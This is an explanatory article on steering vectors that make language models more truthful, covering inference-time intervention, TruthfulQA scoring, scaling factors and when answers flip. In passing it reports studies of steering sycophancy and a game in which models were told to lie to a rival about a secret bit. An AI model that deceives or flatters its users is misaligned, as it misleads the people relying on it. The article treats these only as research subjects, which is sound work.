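# Steering vectors and truthfulness: why adding a fixed vector to a language model's activations corrects some answers and spoils others

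## Background: activations, steering vectors and the TruthfulQA test

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what it writes. The model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the prompt stay the same. Researchers have used steering vectors to shift the topic or mood of a text, to make chat models refuse more or flatter less, and, since 2023, to make answers more truthful. Truthfulness is difficult to steer because the same vector is added for every question, including those the model already answered correctly. Adding the vector at greater strength changes more answers, some of them from true to false.

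### From a prompt to the next token

The language models discussed here are transformers, neural networks that take in text and output a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of one. GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but much of the early steering work used it. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector of 1,600 numbers, called the token's embedding, which then passes through 48 layers of two blocks each. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so a late block works on the sum of the embedding and everything earlier blocks added. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at any point is an activation.

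Each layer begins with an attention block, which carries information from one token to another through several attention heads (25 in GPT-2-XL). For the current token, each head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then takes a weighted average of vectors derived from all of them. Each head does this in its own slice of the space, which is 64 numbers wide in GPT-2-XL, so a researcher can steer one head without steering the others. *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions* (2025) gives the notation for doing so. The feed-forward block comes second and handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix.

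A normalisation step rescales the copy of the stream that each block receives, so that its length is about the same every time. The stream itself keeps its original length. This matters for steering because a block responds mostly to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length.

After the last layer comes one more normalisation, and then a matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits z into probabilities:

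p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

If only two tokens existed, with logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 73% and 27%. Adding 10 to both logits would not change the probabilities, which depend only on the difference between the logits. The program running the model uses the probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

### Adding a vector to the stream

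To steer, a researcher interrupts the computation at a chosen layer and replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the scaling factor, sets how hard the push is. The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered stream. This operation is activation addition.

Researchers usually compute v as a difference of means. They run the model on texts that have the desired property and texts that lack it, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the mean of the second set from the mean of the first. For example, if activations had three numbers instead of 1,600, two truthful texts might produce (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), with a mean of (3, 1, 1), and two false texts might produce (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), with a mean of (1, 2, 1). The steering vector would be the difference, (2, −1, 0). Its third entry is 0 because the third number has the same average in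 both sets, even though it varies a lot within each.

The activation for a new question is (0.5, 2, −1). With α = 1, steering changes it to (2.5, 1, −1). If we treat this as the last layer, ignore normalisation, and use the first two numbers as the logits for "No" and "Yes", the probability of "No" rises from 18% to 82%. With α = −1, it falls to about 1% instead. A real model usually has dozens of nonlinear blocks between the addition and the logits, so nobody can calculate the effect directly from the vector like this.

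When the texts come in matched pairs, averaging the differences pair by pair gives the same vector, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) still defines it that way. Pairing helps because features shared by both texts in a pair, such as topic, grammar and length, cancel out. Any other consistent difference between the two sets remains in v, so if the truthful texts are also more formal, v will partly reflect formality. Adding any vector of the same length might also change some answers, so the 2026 paper compares its vectors with random ones of equal length.

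### Where the method came from

The term "steering vector" is older than this method. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used it in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They kept the weights of a small GPT-2 model fixed and used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make it produce a particular sentence, running a new search for each sentence.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed steering vectors without a search. They ran GPT-2-XL on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result to the activations near the start of a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are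 so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

Two of their other examples bear more directly on truth. A vector built from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France", with a coefficient of 10, made the model send visitors looking for the tower to the Vatican. So the operation is perfectly capable of turning a true answer false. And when they raised the coefficient on a wedding vector to 100, the output fell apart into half-grammatical fragments. (These are hand-picked demonstrations, as the paper acknowledges, and several other vectors did nothing useful.)

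A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over 290 to 1,000 pairs for each of seven behaviours, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. The two prompts in each pair contained the same two-option question and differed only in the answer letter at the end. At run time, they added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. On 50 held-out questions about hallucination, the larger model gave the made-up answer an average probability of 0.54 without steering, 0.78 with the vector added and 0.42 with it subtracted. They also found that multiplying the vector by larger numbers degraded the written text, so they limited the range of multipliers.

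### Why steer for truth at all

Researchers hope that a single vector can make a model more accurate about history, nutrition and law all at once because the model's activations may contain information that separates true statements from false ones. The written answer also depends on other things, such as how often a claim appears in the training text, so it can be false even when the activations contain that information. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), who built a truthfulness method called Truth Forest, describe this as a gap between discerning truth and generating it. Inference-time intervention, a 2023 method by Kenneth Li and colleagues, starts from the same premise.

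Adding a fixed vector in the right direction might lead later layers to use information that is already in the activations. But it cannot supply a fact the model never learned, because the vector is the same for every question and so cannot contain the answer to any particular one.

Turner and colleagues call this gap an "elicitation overhang". As evidence for it, they point out that asking a model to reason step by step raises its scores considerably without giving it any new facts. This shows that a plain question does not bring out everything a model can do, but it is weaker evidence for a general representation of truth that one vector could exploit. Nearly all of this work relies on the benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced in *TruthfulQA*. They chose not to score what a model "knows", arguing that interpretability research could not yet determine it.

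### TruthfulQA and its written answers

TruthfulQA has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin and colleagues wrote them to provoke "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. For example, GPT-3 wrongly answered China when asked where fortune cookies originated, but correctly answered the United States when asked about chocolate chip cookies. Lin and colleagues used lightly edited questions like the second as controls, to check that the wording of the benchmark questions was not causing the false answers.

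They also tested draft questions on the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they then wrote another 380 without testing them. In the original results, larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, but that pattern has since reversed. These questions are promising for steering because a model that has learned a popular misconception has quite plausibly learned the correction too.

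In the main version of the test, the model writes its own answer. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score for truthfulness. They therefore also score informativeness, which is whether the answer gives information that bears on the question. With the default prompt, 20.4% of the largest GPT-3's answers were true. A prompt that told it to be truthful raised this to 58.1%, but most of the gain came from answers that said less. The share of informative answers fell from 97.6% to 63.3%, and the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. A human who took the test scored 94% for true answers and 87% for answers that were both.

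Lin and colleagues compute the combined score, true\*informative, by multiplying each answer's truth and informativeness scores and then averaging the products. Multiplying the two overall percentages can give a much higher number. For example, 58.1% times 63.3% is about 37%, but only 21.4% of answers were both true and informative. The gap arises because so many of the true answers were uninformative.

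Human grading is slow and expensive, so Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 to judge truth, using about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model-written answers with human labels. They report that it agrees with human verdicts 90–96% of the time for models whose answers it had not trained on, but some of their detailed results are lower. For example, agreement was about 80% when a prompt led the largest GPT-3 to answer in the style of a blog post. A second fine-tuned model grades informativeness. Errors at these rates are tolerable when the difference between two methods is large, but less so when a steering paper reports a gain of a few points.

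### MC1, MC2 and the score for guessing

The multiple-choice versions need no judge. *LoFiT* (2024) describes the two standard scores, MC1 and MC2. For both, the evaluator separately computes the probability that the model would write each listed answer after the question, rather than asking the model to pick a letter. MC1 uses a list with one correct answer and gives a point if that answer has the highest probability, otherwise zero. MC2 uses a list with several correct answers and records their combined share of the total probability.

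MC1 and MC2-style scores respond differently to small changes in probability. Suppose a question has one true answer with probability 0.02 and two false ones with 0.03 and 0.05. The question scores zero on MC1. If steering raises the true answer to 0.028 and leaves the others alone, the true share of the probability rises from 20% to about 26%, and an MC2-style score rises with it. The MC1 score stays at zero until the true answer becomes more probable than the false answer at 0.05. MC1 therefore counts the questions where the true answer is the most probable, which makes it the natural score for counting answers that flip.

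Random guessing scores 22.6% on MC1, or about 185 of the 817 questions, according to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model. This is an average, because questions have from 2 to 13 options and a guess among k options is right with probability 1/k. *LoFiT* describes a typical question as having 4–5 options in all, while *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a later post by the benchmark's creators, gives 4–5 wrong options plus the right one. If every question had five or six options, guessing would score only 17–20%, but questions with fewer options raise the average. For example, if half the questions had three options and half had seven, the mean would be five options and guessing would score 24%. So 22.6% is compatible with a typical list of about five. Steering strong enough to make the model's choices random would therefore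 leave MC1 near 22.6%, rather than near zero.

The same post recommends replacing these lists with one true and one false answer per question, partly because a model shown a long list can often identify the odd one out. With two options, guessing scores 50%. Panickssery and colleagues had already used a two-option version to test whether their sycophancy vector, which makes a model agree with its user, affects truthfulness. Subtracting the vector from the larger Llama 2 raised the average probability of the correct option from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the average to 0.57. The effect of subtraction varied by category. It raised the probability from 0.73 to 0.84 on questions about misinformation, but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.66 on religion and from 0.73 to 0.68 on stereotypes. The average category has only a couple of dozen questions, so each of these shifts is weak evidence on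 its own.

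## How inference-time intervention finds and adds a truthful direction

Panickssery and colleagues added one vector to the whole residual stream. Inference-time intervention (ITI) instead adds a small vector to each of a few dozen attention heads, spread over many layers. Li, Patel and colleagues developed it in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) using LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model from the same year. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, 1,024 in all, and each head outputs 128 numbers per token. Li and colleagues expected only some heads to carry information about truth and wanted to disturb the rest of the model as little as possible.

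### From labelled answers to a push on each head

The training data come from TruthfulQA itself. Each question has on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers, so joining every answer to its question gives roughly 5,900 pairs, each labeled true or false. Li and colleagues run the model on each pair and record every head's output at the last token, where the head can attend to the complete answer.

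They then train a linear probe on each head. This is a simple classifier that takes the head's output x and estimates the probability that the answer is true:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))

Here w is a list of 128 weights learned in training, and w·x is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its weight. Li and colleagues trained the probes on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The best probe classified 83.3% of the test pairs correctly, while many others did no better than guessing. Li and colleagues then ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy and kept the top K.

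The version that works best uses the probes only to rank the heads. For each selected head, the truthful direction θ is the mean output for true answers minus the mean output for false ones, rescaled to length 1. Projecting all the head's recorded outputs onto θ gives one number per answer, and σ is the standard deviation of those numbers. The program adds ασθ to the head's output at every token the model generates.

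Multiplying by σ scales the added vector to each head's normal variation. If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the vector has length 3, or 15 of that head's standard deviations. The rescaling removes the original length of the mean difference, so two heads with the same σ get vectors of equal length, even if true and false answers are far apart in one head and barely apart in the other.

### Why the edit is the same for every question

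A head outputs 128 numbers but the residual stream of LLaMA-7B has 4,096, so the model multiplies each head's output by a matrix Qₕ before adding it to the stream. With ITI switched on, the stream x becomes

x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ(oₕ + ασₕθₕ)

where oₕ is the normal output of head h, and θₕ is zero for every head that ITI leaves alone. Multiplying out the bracket gives

x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕoₕ + α Σₕ σₕQₕθₕ

The first two terms are what the model would compute without the edit. Everything in the last term is fixed before the model receives the question. If we write v for Σₕ σₕQₕθₕ, the edit adds αv, so it is ordinary activation addition with one steering vector for each layer that contains a selected head.

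ITI therefore needs no special program at run time, because αv can go in the bias, a constant vector that many neural network layers add to their output whatever the input. The paper's code repository, likenneth's *honest_llama*, includes a script that writes αv into the biases, and likenneth's *honest_llama2_chat_7B* is a Llama 2 model with the vectors already built in. The added numbers for that model take up about 0.14 megabytes in total.

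The match is not quite exact in practice because a bias acts on every token, including those in the user's prompt, while the original method steers only the tokens after the prompt. The repository therefore recommends applying the biases only after the prompt to reproduce ITI faithfully.

ITI adds the same vector, αv, for every question, whether the model was about to give a true answer or a false one. The effect can still vary because each question produces a different activation and the later layers are nonlinear.

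### Which direction to add

Li and colleagues compared four methods of finding the direction θ. They used half the questions to find the directions and the other half to test them, then swapped the halves. They tuned the strength separately for each method.

| Direction added to LLaMA-7B's heads | true\*informative |
|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% |
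| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% |

Contrast-consistent search uses no true-or-false labels. It looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. The random directions did almost nothing, so the gain from the difference of means doesn't come from merely disturbing the model. It may seem odd that the probe weights did so much worse than the difference of means, since they were trained to tell true answers from false ones.

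A small example shows how the probe's direction can differ from the mean difference. Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, and true answers average 2 higher than false ones on the first and 0.5 higher on the second. The mean difference is then (2, 0.5). Among answers with the same label, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. If the two vary independently and follow normal distributions, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of (0.5, 2). The second number gets four times as much weight because a change of a given size in it is stronger evidence of whether an answer is true. Steering along those weights would therefore move the second number four times as far as the first, although true and false answers differ mainly on the first. A step of length 1 in the probe's direction moves the head's output only 0.47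 along the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this more systematically in three newer models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They built a series of directions running from a probe of the kind in the example to the mean difference, and added each one to the residual stream. To compare the directions fairly, they adjusted the strengths so that each direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probe for truthfulness moved the margin between the true answer and the best false one only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did, and no direction in between was clearly better than the mean difference. Their probes come from a formula rather than from training, so the exact percentages may not carry over to ITI's probes, but Li and colleagues also found that the mean difference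 steered better than the probe.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that mean-difference directions classify statements about as accurately as trained probes and have more influence on what the model outputs. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) put most of their weight on directions with almost no causal effect on the output. In one test case, over 90% of the weight was on a single direction along which the activations hardly varied. Probes trained with regularisation put their weight on directions that did affect the output.

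The choice between a trained probe and a mean difference matters less when the two classes are well separated. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. For compassion, the similarity was 0.98 or higher in both models tested. For honesty, it was 0.94 in a Llama model but 0.80 in a Qwen model, whose honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. ITI's best head misclassifies about one answer in six, so its classes overlap quite a lot, and we should expect a large gap between the two methods.

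A theoretical argument also supports using the mean difference. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract whether a statement is true, and many linear readouts would fit the same labelled data. The research group EleutherAI showed that editing along the mean difference is optimal in the worst case over such readouts. This is a reason to choose it when the readout is unknown, though another direction could still work better in a particular model.

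### Which heads to steer

Li and colleagues also tried two alternatives to steering the heads with the highest probe accuracy. Steering every head did not make the answers more truthful than steering the selected ones. Selecting individual features, meaning single numbers within the heads' outputs, gave the highest share of true answers, 55.3%, against 45.1% for selected heads. But its true\*informative score was only 39.2%, below the 42.3% for selected heads. If that score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, about 29% of the answers were uninformative when individual features were selected.

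Selecting features produced the most "truthful" of these settings, but it also did by far the most damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Cross-entropy measures this ability on ordinary text as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. It was 2.16 for the unsteered model, about as uncertain as a choice among 9 equally likely tokens, and 4.01 with selected features, about as uncertain as a choice among 55.

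Steering too many heads does similar harm. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of steered heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which scores 28.5% on MC1 without steering. With ITI, the model scored 31.4% with ten heads steered, 25.2% with a hundred, and 17.8% with all 1,024, below the 22.6% expected from random guessing.

Zhan and colleagues also replaced the linear probes. Their method, REAL, compresses each head's output into a short sequence of discrete codes and ranks the heads by how well those codes separate true answers from false ones. With 48 heads, ITI's selection scored 32.8% on MC1 and REAL's scored 36.9%, although both used difference-of-means vectors. The difference was much larger for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 40.2% without steering, 44.4% with REAL and 24.5% with ITI, almost as low as guessing. Zhan and colleagues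 think the likely cause of ITI's low score is grouped-query attention, a design in newer models in which several heads share part of their computation.

High probe accuracy is therefore not a reliable sign that a head is a good place to add the vector. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) write in *LocUS* that selecting heads limits where the vector is added but doesn't remove unrelated differences between the two sets of examples from the vector itself. They also tried ITI on behaviours other than truthfulness, with mixed results. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ITI raised the toxicity score from 0.24 to 0.33, while adding the mean difference at every layer lowered it to 0.04.

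### Do the chosen heads contain the truth?

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, replicated ITI to test whether its success shows that the selected heads are where the model represents truth. They used Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, and steered the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For comparison, they also computed ITI vectors for 16 random sets of 16 heads each.

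Initial results suggested that the choice of heads mattered. Steering the selected heads gave much higher true\*informative scores than steering random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random sets often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch replaced ITI's vectors with edits that they trained directly to make true answers more probable relative to false ones. The trained edits did far better than ITI at both sets of heads, and the random heads were now often as good as the selected ones. Both sets came close to the result of training the edit across all heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone worked about as well. None of the five had an accurate probe. They conclude that a successful edit at some location is little or no evidence that the model represents truth there.

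I think this comparison applies less directly to steering vectors because the trained edit is not constant. It replaces ITI's fixed α with a factor a·o, where a is a learned vector and o contains the outputs of all the heads in that layer. Only the place where the edit was added was random, so its strength could still depend on any head in the layer, including those with accurate probes.

The result is strong evidence against locating truth in ITI's 16 heads. It does not show that a fixed vector would work equally well anywhere, because with ITI's own vectors, the selected heads clearly did better than other heads.

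Results for other behaviours also differ on how much the choice of heads matters. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) ranks heads by their direct contribution to the output logits. Steering a random half of the heads instead was worse in every setting and made the output collapse about 17 times as often. But *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports that, in models that process images, steering heads picked by several published scores worked no better than steering random heads from the same layers.

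### The 2023 results and the choice of strength

Li and colleagues got their main LLaMA-7B result with only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, which is about 41 questions and a few hundred labelled answers. ITI raised true\*informative from 30.5% to 43.5%. Cross-entropy rose from 2.16 to 2.48, equivalent to going from 9 equally likely tokens to 12. The KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the unsteered model's and is zero if they haven't moved, was 0.40. (The 42.3% in the table above comes from a different split of the data, so the two figures don't show that using fewer questions is better.)

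ITI improved the model's written answers but barely changed its multiple-choice accuracy (MC1), which rose from 25.7% to 25.9%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than ITI, with a true\*informative score of 49.5%, and combining the two gave 51.4%.

ITI had a larger effect on Alpaca, where the true\*informative score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. It also helped Vicuna, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA. These results date from 2023, and all of these models are weak by current standards. The same method failed badly on Qwen2.5, a later model.

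No theory determines K and α, so Li and colleagues tried a range of values for both and chose K = 48 and α = 15 for LLaMA-7B. As α increases, the true\*informative score rises at first as more answers become true, then falls as the answers become less informative.

Vaguer answers can't be the whole explanation for the fall, because accuracy also rises and then falls on MC1, where the model only assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers. When Zhan and colleagues steered 48 heads of the Llama 2 chat model with ITI, MC1 accuracy rose from 28.5% without steering to 34.5% at a strength of 5 and 35.2% at 10, the best strength they tried for this model. It then fell to 32.1% at 15, 26.1% at 20 (worse than without steering) and 21.9% at 30 (about what guessing would give).

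## What the scaling factor measures and when an answer flips

ITI worked best on LLaMA-7B with α = 15. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) made Google's Gemma 2 27B less sycophantic with α = 2,000 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B less sycophantic with α = 200. None of these numbers means much by itself, because they multiply vectors of different lengths and the models' own activations also differ in length. Gemma therefore did not need a push 130 times as hard as LLaMA did, even though its α was about 130 times as large.

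### What one unit of α means

ITI measures α in standard deviations of a head's output, so the length of one unit varies between heads and between directions within the same head. The same α can therefore disturb a model by very different amounts, even within one paper. When *Inference-Time Intervention* compared directions, the best α was 5 for contrast-consistent search and 20 for the mean difference. Random directions also did best at 20, but they changed the next-token probabilities far less, with a KL divergence of 0.02 against 0.27 for the mean difference.

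Other researchers multiply the mean difference without rescaling it first. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately does this, so the example texts determine how large a change α = 1 makes. Kelkar and colleagues first divide the vector by its own length, so their α is the length of the vector they add. They tried values up to 5,000 on Gemma but only up to 500 on Qwen, because Qwen's activations are shorter at the layer they steered. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses a fourth convention, which rescales every vector to the length of the model's mean activation.

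Some real lengths show how much this matters. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that processes images and text, gives average activation lengths of about 244 to 391 at three layers, and mean differences with lengths of 33 to 59. Suppose, then, that an activation has length 300 and the mean difference has length 45. With α = 2, the conventions give:

| What α multiplies | Length of the push | Relative to the activation |
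|---|---|---|
| A vector of length 1 | 2 | 0.7% |
| The raw mean difference | 90 | 30% |
| A vector as long as the activation | 600 | 200% |

The same α is negligible in the first row and overwhelming in the last. ITI has no row because the length of the vector it adds depends on which heads it steers.

### Measuring the push against the activation

A fairer comparison divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activation that receives it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes this as

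η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of unsteered activations at that layer. In the example above, the raw mean difference with α = 2 has η = 0.3. The ratio makes sense because each block receives a rescaled copy of the stream. If the stream were ten times as long, the same vector would make up about a tenth as much of that copy.

Activation length can vary about tenfold between layers of a single model. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) found that the median length in Gemma-2-9B was 83 at layer 8 and 860 at layer 40. An added vector of length 40 would be 48% of the median at layer 8 and less than 5% at layer 40.

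Some researchers set the strength in these units from the start. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the push to a chosen fraction of the activation length at that layer, so that models of different sizes can be compared. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) use a fraction of each token's own activation length. The direction of their push is fixed but its length varies from token to token, so their method does not quite add a fixed vector.

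According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), activation lengths are fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but vary much more in Gemma. If a token's activation is half the average length, a fixed vector is twice as large relative to that activation as η indicates.

Equal η does not guarantee an equal effect either. Raj steered four models towards or away from seven behaviours, measuring each behaviour by the probability of the matching answer. The learned vectors shifted that probability by 0.124 on average in the intended direction, while random vectors of the same length shifted it by 0.004 or less in every model. The effect also depends on the depth at which the vector is added. With η fixed at 0.2, the average effect of one behaviour's vector on the other behaviours was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's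 depth and 0.006–0.016 at six other depths.

η was a better guide to general disturbance. Across 56 steered settings, its rank correlation with the loss of accuracy in predicting ordinary text was 0.82. It is therefore useful for judging whether a push is large, but researchers still have to find the best strength for each model by trial.

### Spreading the strength over layers

η describes a single addition, and many methods steer several layers at once. The residual stream carries each added vector forward, so the pushes accumulate. If ten layers each add a vector of length 10, the total length is 100 when all the vectors point the same way and about 32 when they are at right angles to each other, even before later blocks respond. A study that reports α = 10 at ten layers may therefore push harder than one that reports α = 50 at one layer.

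*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) tests whether it matters how steering strength is distributed across layers when the total stays the same. The paper's own method uses a bell curve, with the strongest push at a central layer and weaker ones on either side. The tests use MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's belief and then pressures the model to say something else. A higher score means that the model contradicts its belief less often, so MASK measures honesty rather than factual accuracy.

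| Distribution of the same total strength | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.8 | 27.0 |
| Even, in a band around the best single layer | 11.9 | 23.9 |
| Even, over all layers | 24.3 | 31.2 |
| Random | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| Bell curve | 38.0 | 33.9 |

On Llama, the same total strength nearly doubled or nearly halved the honesty score, depending on how it was distributed across layers. In six of seven models, distributing the strength in a bell curve across layers scored higher than steering at one layer. The exception was Mistral 7B, which scored 40.7 with one layer and 32.9 with the bell curve.

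Two things weaken the comparison a little. Góral and colleagues tuned the bell curve on validation data, which probably helped it. They also held the total steering strength constant in raw units. If activations get longer with depth in these models, as they do in Gemma, an even distribution changes the early layers much more relative to the length of their activations. Some of the bell curve's advantage may come from steering those layers less.

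### The lead of the true answer

Whatever the unit, an answer flips when steering changes which option is the most probable. For a multiple-choice question, let

m = log p(best true option) − log p(best false option)

before steering. The model is right when m is positive. If m = −0.4, the false option is about 1.5 times as probable as the true one, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5. (MC1 has only one true option, so "best true option" just means that one.)

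Let s be the change in this lead per unit of α, measured near α = 0. For small pushes, the steered lead is approximately

m + αs

and the answer flips when this changes sign, at α = −m/s. If that value is negative, or if s is zero, no positive α flips the answer.

Here are four invented questions, each with one true and one false option. The last three columns give the steered lead.

| Invented question | m | s | α = 3 | α = 6 | α = 9 |
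|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: corrected early | −0.4 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.80 | +1.40 |
| B: corrected late | −2.4 | +0.30 | −1.50 | −0.60 | +0.30 |
| C: spoiled | +0.6 | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.75 |
| D: never moved | −1.0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Question A flips at α = 2, C at 4 and B at 8. The model gets only C right without steering, A and C at α = 3, only A at α = 6, and A and B at α = 9. The score is two at both α = 3 and α = 9, so the score alone doesn't show that C was lost. Corrected and spoiled answers therefore need separate counts.

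In this model, a wrong answer becomes right at strength α if its slope s is greater than |m|/α, and a right answer becomes wrong if s is below −|m|/α. Raising α moves both thresholds closer to zero, so the numbers of corrected and spoiled answers can only grow. A large enough α will spoil any right answer whose slope is negative.

The average slope can hide this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar lead, the difference in logits between the desired and undesired answers. It summarises a vector by the slope of the average lead as the multiplier goes from −1.5 to 1.5, and separately reports the share of "anti-steerable" questions, whose leads shrink. The four invented questions have a healthy average slope of about +0.09, yet one in four is anti-steerable. (An anti-steerable question need not flip at any strength in use: with m = 3 and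 s = −0.1, it stays correct until α = 30.)

A slope can be negative because the direction favours a particular answer instead of the truth. Jayabahu had models play a game in which they were supposed to lie to a rival about a secret bit, 0 or 1, and steered them along directions fitted to separate the two values. In a version where Qwen2.5-14B had to infer the bit, going from a negative push to an equally large positive one raised the share of truthful answers from 52.6% to 68.9% when the bit was 1, but lowered it from 18.6% to 11.4% when the bit was 0.

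### Do the closest margins flip first?

Answers flip in order of |m|/|s|, smallest first, so an answer with a small margin can flip later than one with a wide margin if its slope is small enough. If all slopes were the same size, the order would depend only on |m|. Unless slopes are much larger on questions with wide margins, we should expect the early flips to be mostly on answers the model was unsure about.

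In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested ITI on four reasoning benchmarks with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and found that it helped most when the model was least confident. The net gain in accuracy was 9.8 percentage points among the least confident 5% of answers, 5.1 points among the least confident quarter and 2.1 points overall, which implies a gain of about 1 point among the more confident three quarters.

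This support is indirect because average confidence per token is not the same as m. Unconfident answers are presumably also wrong more often, so there are more of them to correct. We also can't tell from a net gain how many correct answers ITI spoiled in each group.

### Why an answer can flip back

The formula m + αs can fail even if the log-probability of every option changes linearly with α. Suppose the true option's lead is −0.4 + 0.2α over one false option and 1.5 − 0.15α over another. The answer becomes true at α = 2, when the true option overtakes the first false option, and false again at α = 10, when the second false option overtakes the true one. The lead over the *best* false option is the smaller of the two leads, so its slope changes when a different false option becomes the best.

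Normalisation, attention weights and feed-forward blocks also respond nonlinearly to the altered stream, so the lead does not follow a straight line as α changes, and s measured near α = 0 may not hold further from zero. For example, if a question's lead were −1 + 0.3α − 0.02α², the answer would become true at α = 5 and false again at α = 10. A straight-line estimate from the first two terms would have it become true at about α = 3.3 and stay true.

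Something like this probably explains why ITI's MC1 accuracy on the Llama 2 chat model fell to chance at the highest strength Zhan and colleagues reported. Straight lines would produce the same fall only if roughly four fifths of the questions had slopes that were negative, zero or too small to matter. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the original slopes no longer apply at such strengths.

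### Should flips rise steadily with α?

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, propose "monotonic scaling" as part of the definition of a truth direction. As α increases, both the model's likelihood of being truthful and the percentage of answers that flip should rise steadily. They adapted this criterion from earlier work on refusal.

The two requirements are not equivalent. In the invented example, the total number of flips rises one at a time from zero to three as α goes from 0 to 9, while the number of correct answers goes up, down and up again. In the straight-line model with two options, flips accumulate along any direction, even a random one. A steady rise in flips is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth. A steady rise in correct answers would be much better evidence, because it would require at least as many helpful flips as harmful ones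 at every step.

Yu and colleagues report no sweep over α, so their main experiments did not test either requirement. They gave Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and asked for a "Yes" or "No". They then ablated the learned direction, removing the activation's component along it, and counted how many correct answers became wrong. Ablation has no adjustable strength, because the activation determines how much is removed.

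Steering with a single direction switched 98.6–100% of the answers in each of the five models. Yu and colleagues also tested sets of two to five directions at right angles to each other, sampling random mixtures from each set. Qwen 7B's answers still switched every time, but the rate for Gemma 2B fell to 27.1% with five directions. These are large causal effects, but every counted switch is a harmful flip. The models answered almost everything correctly before steering, so the experiment provides little evidence about correcting mistakes.

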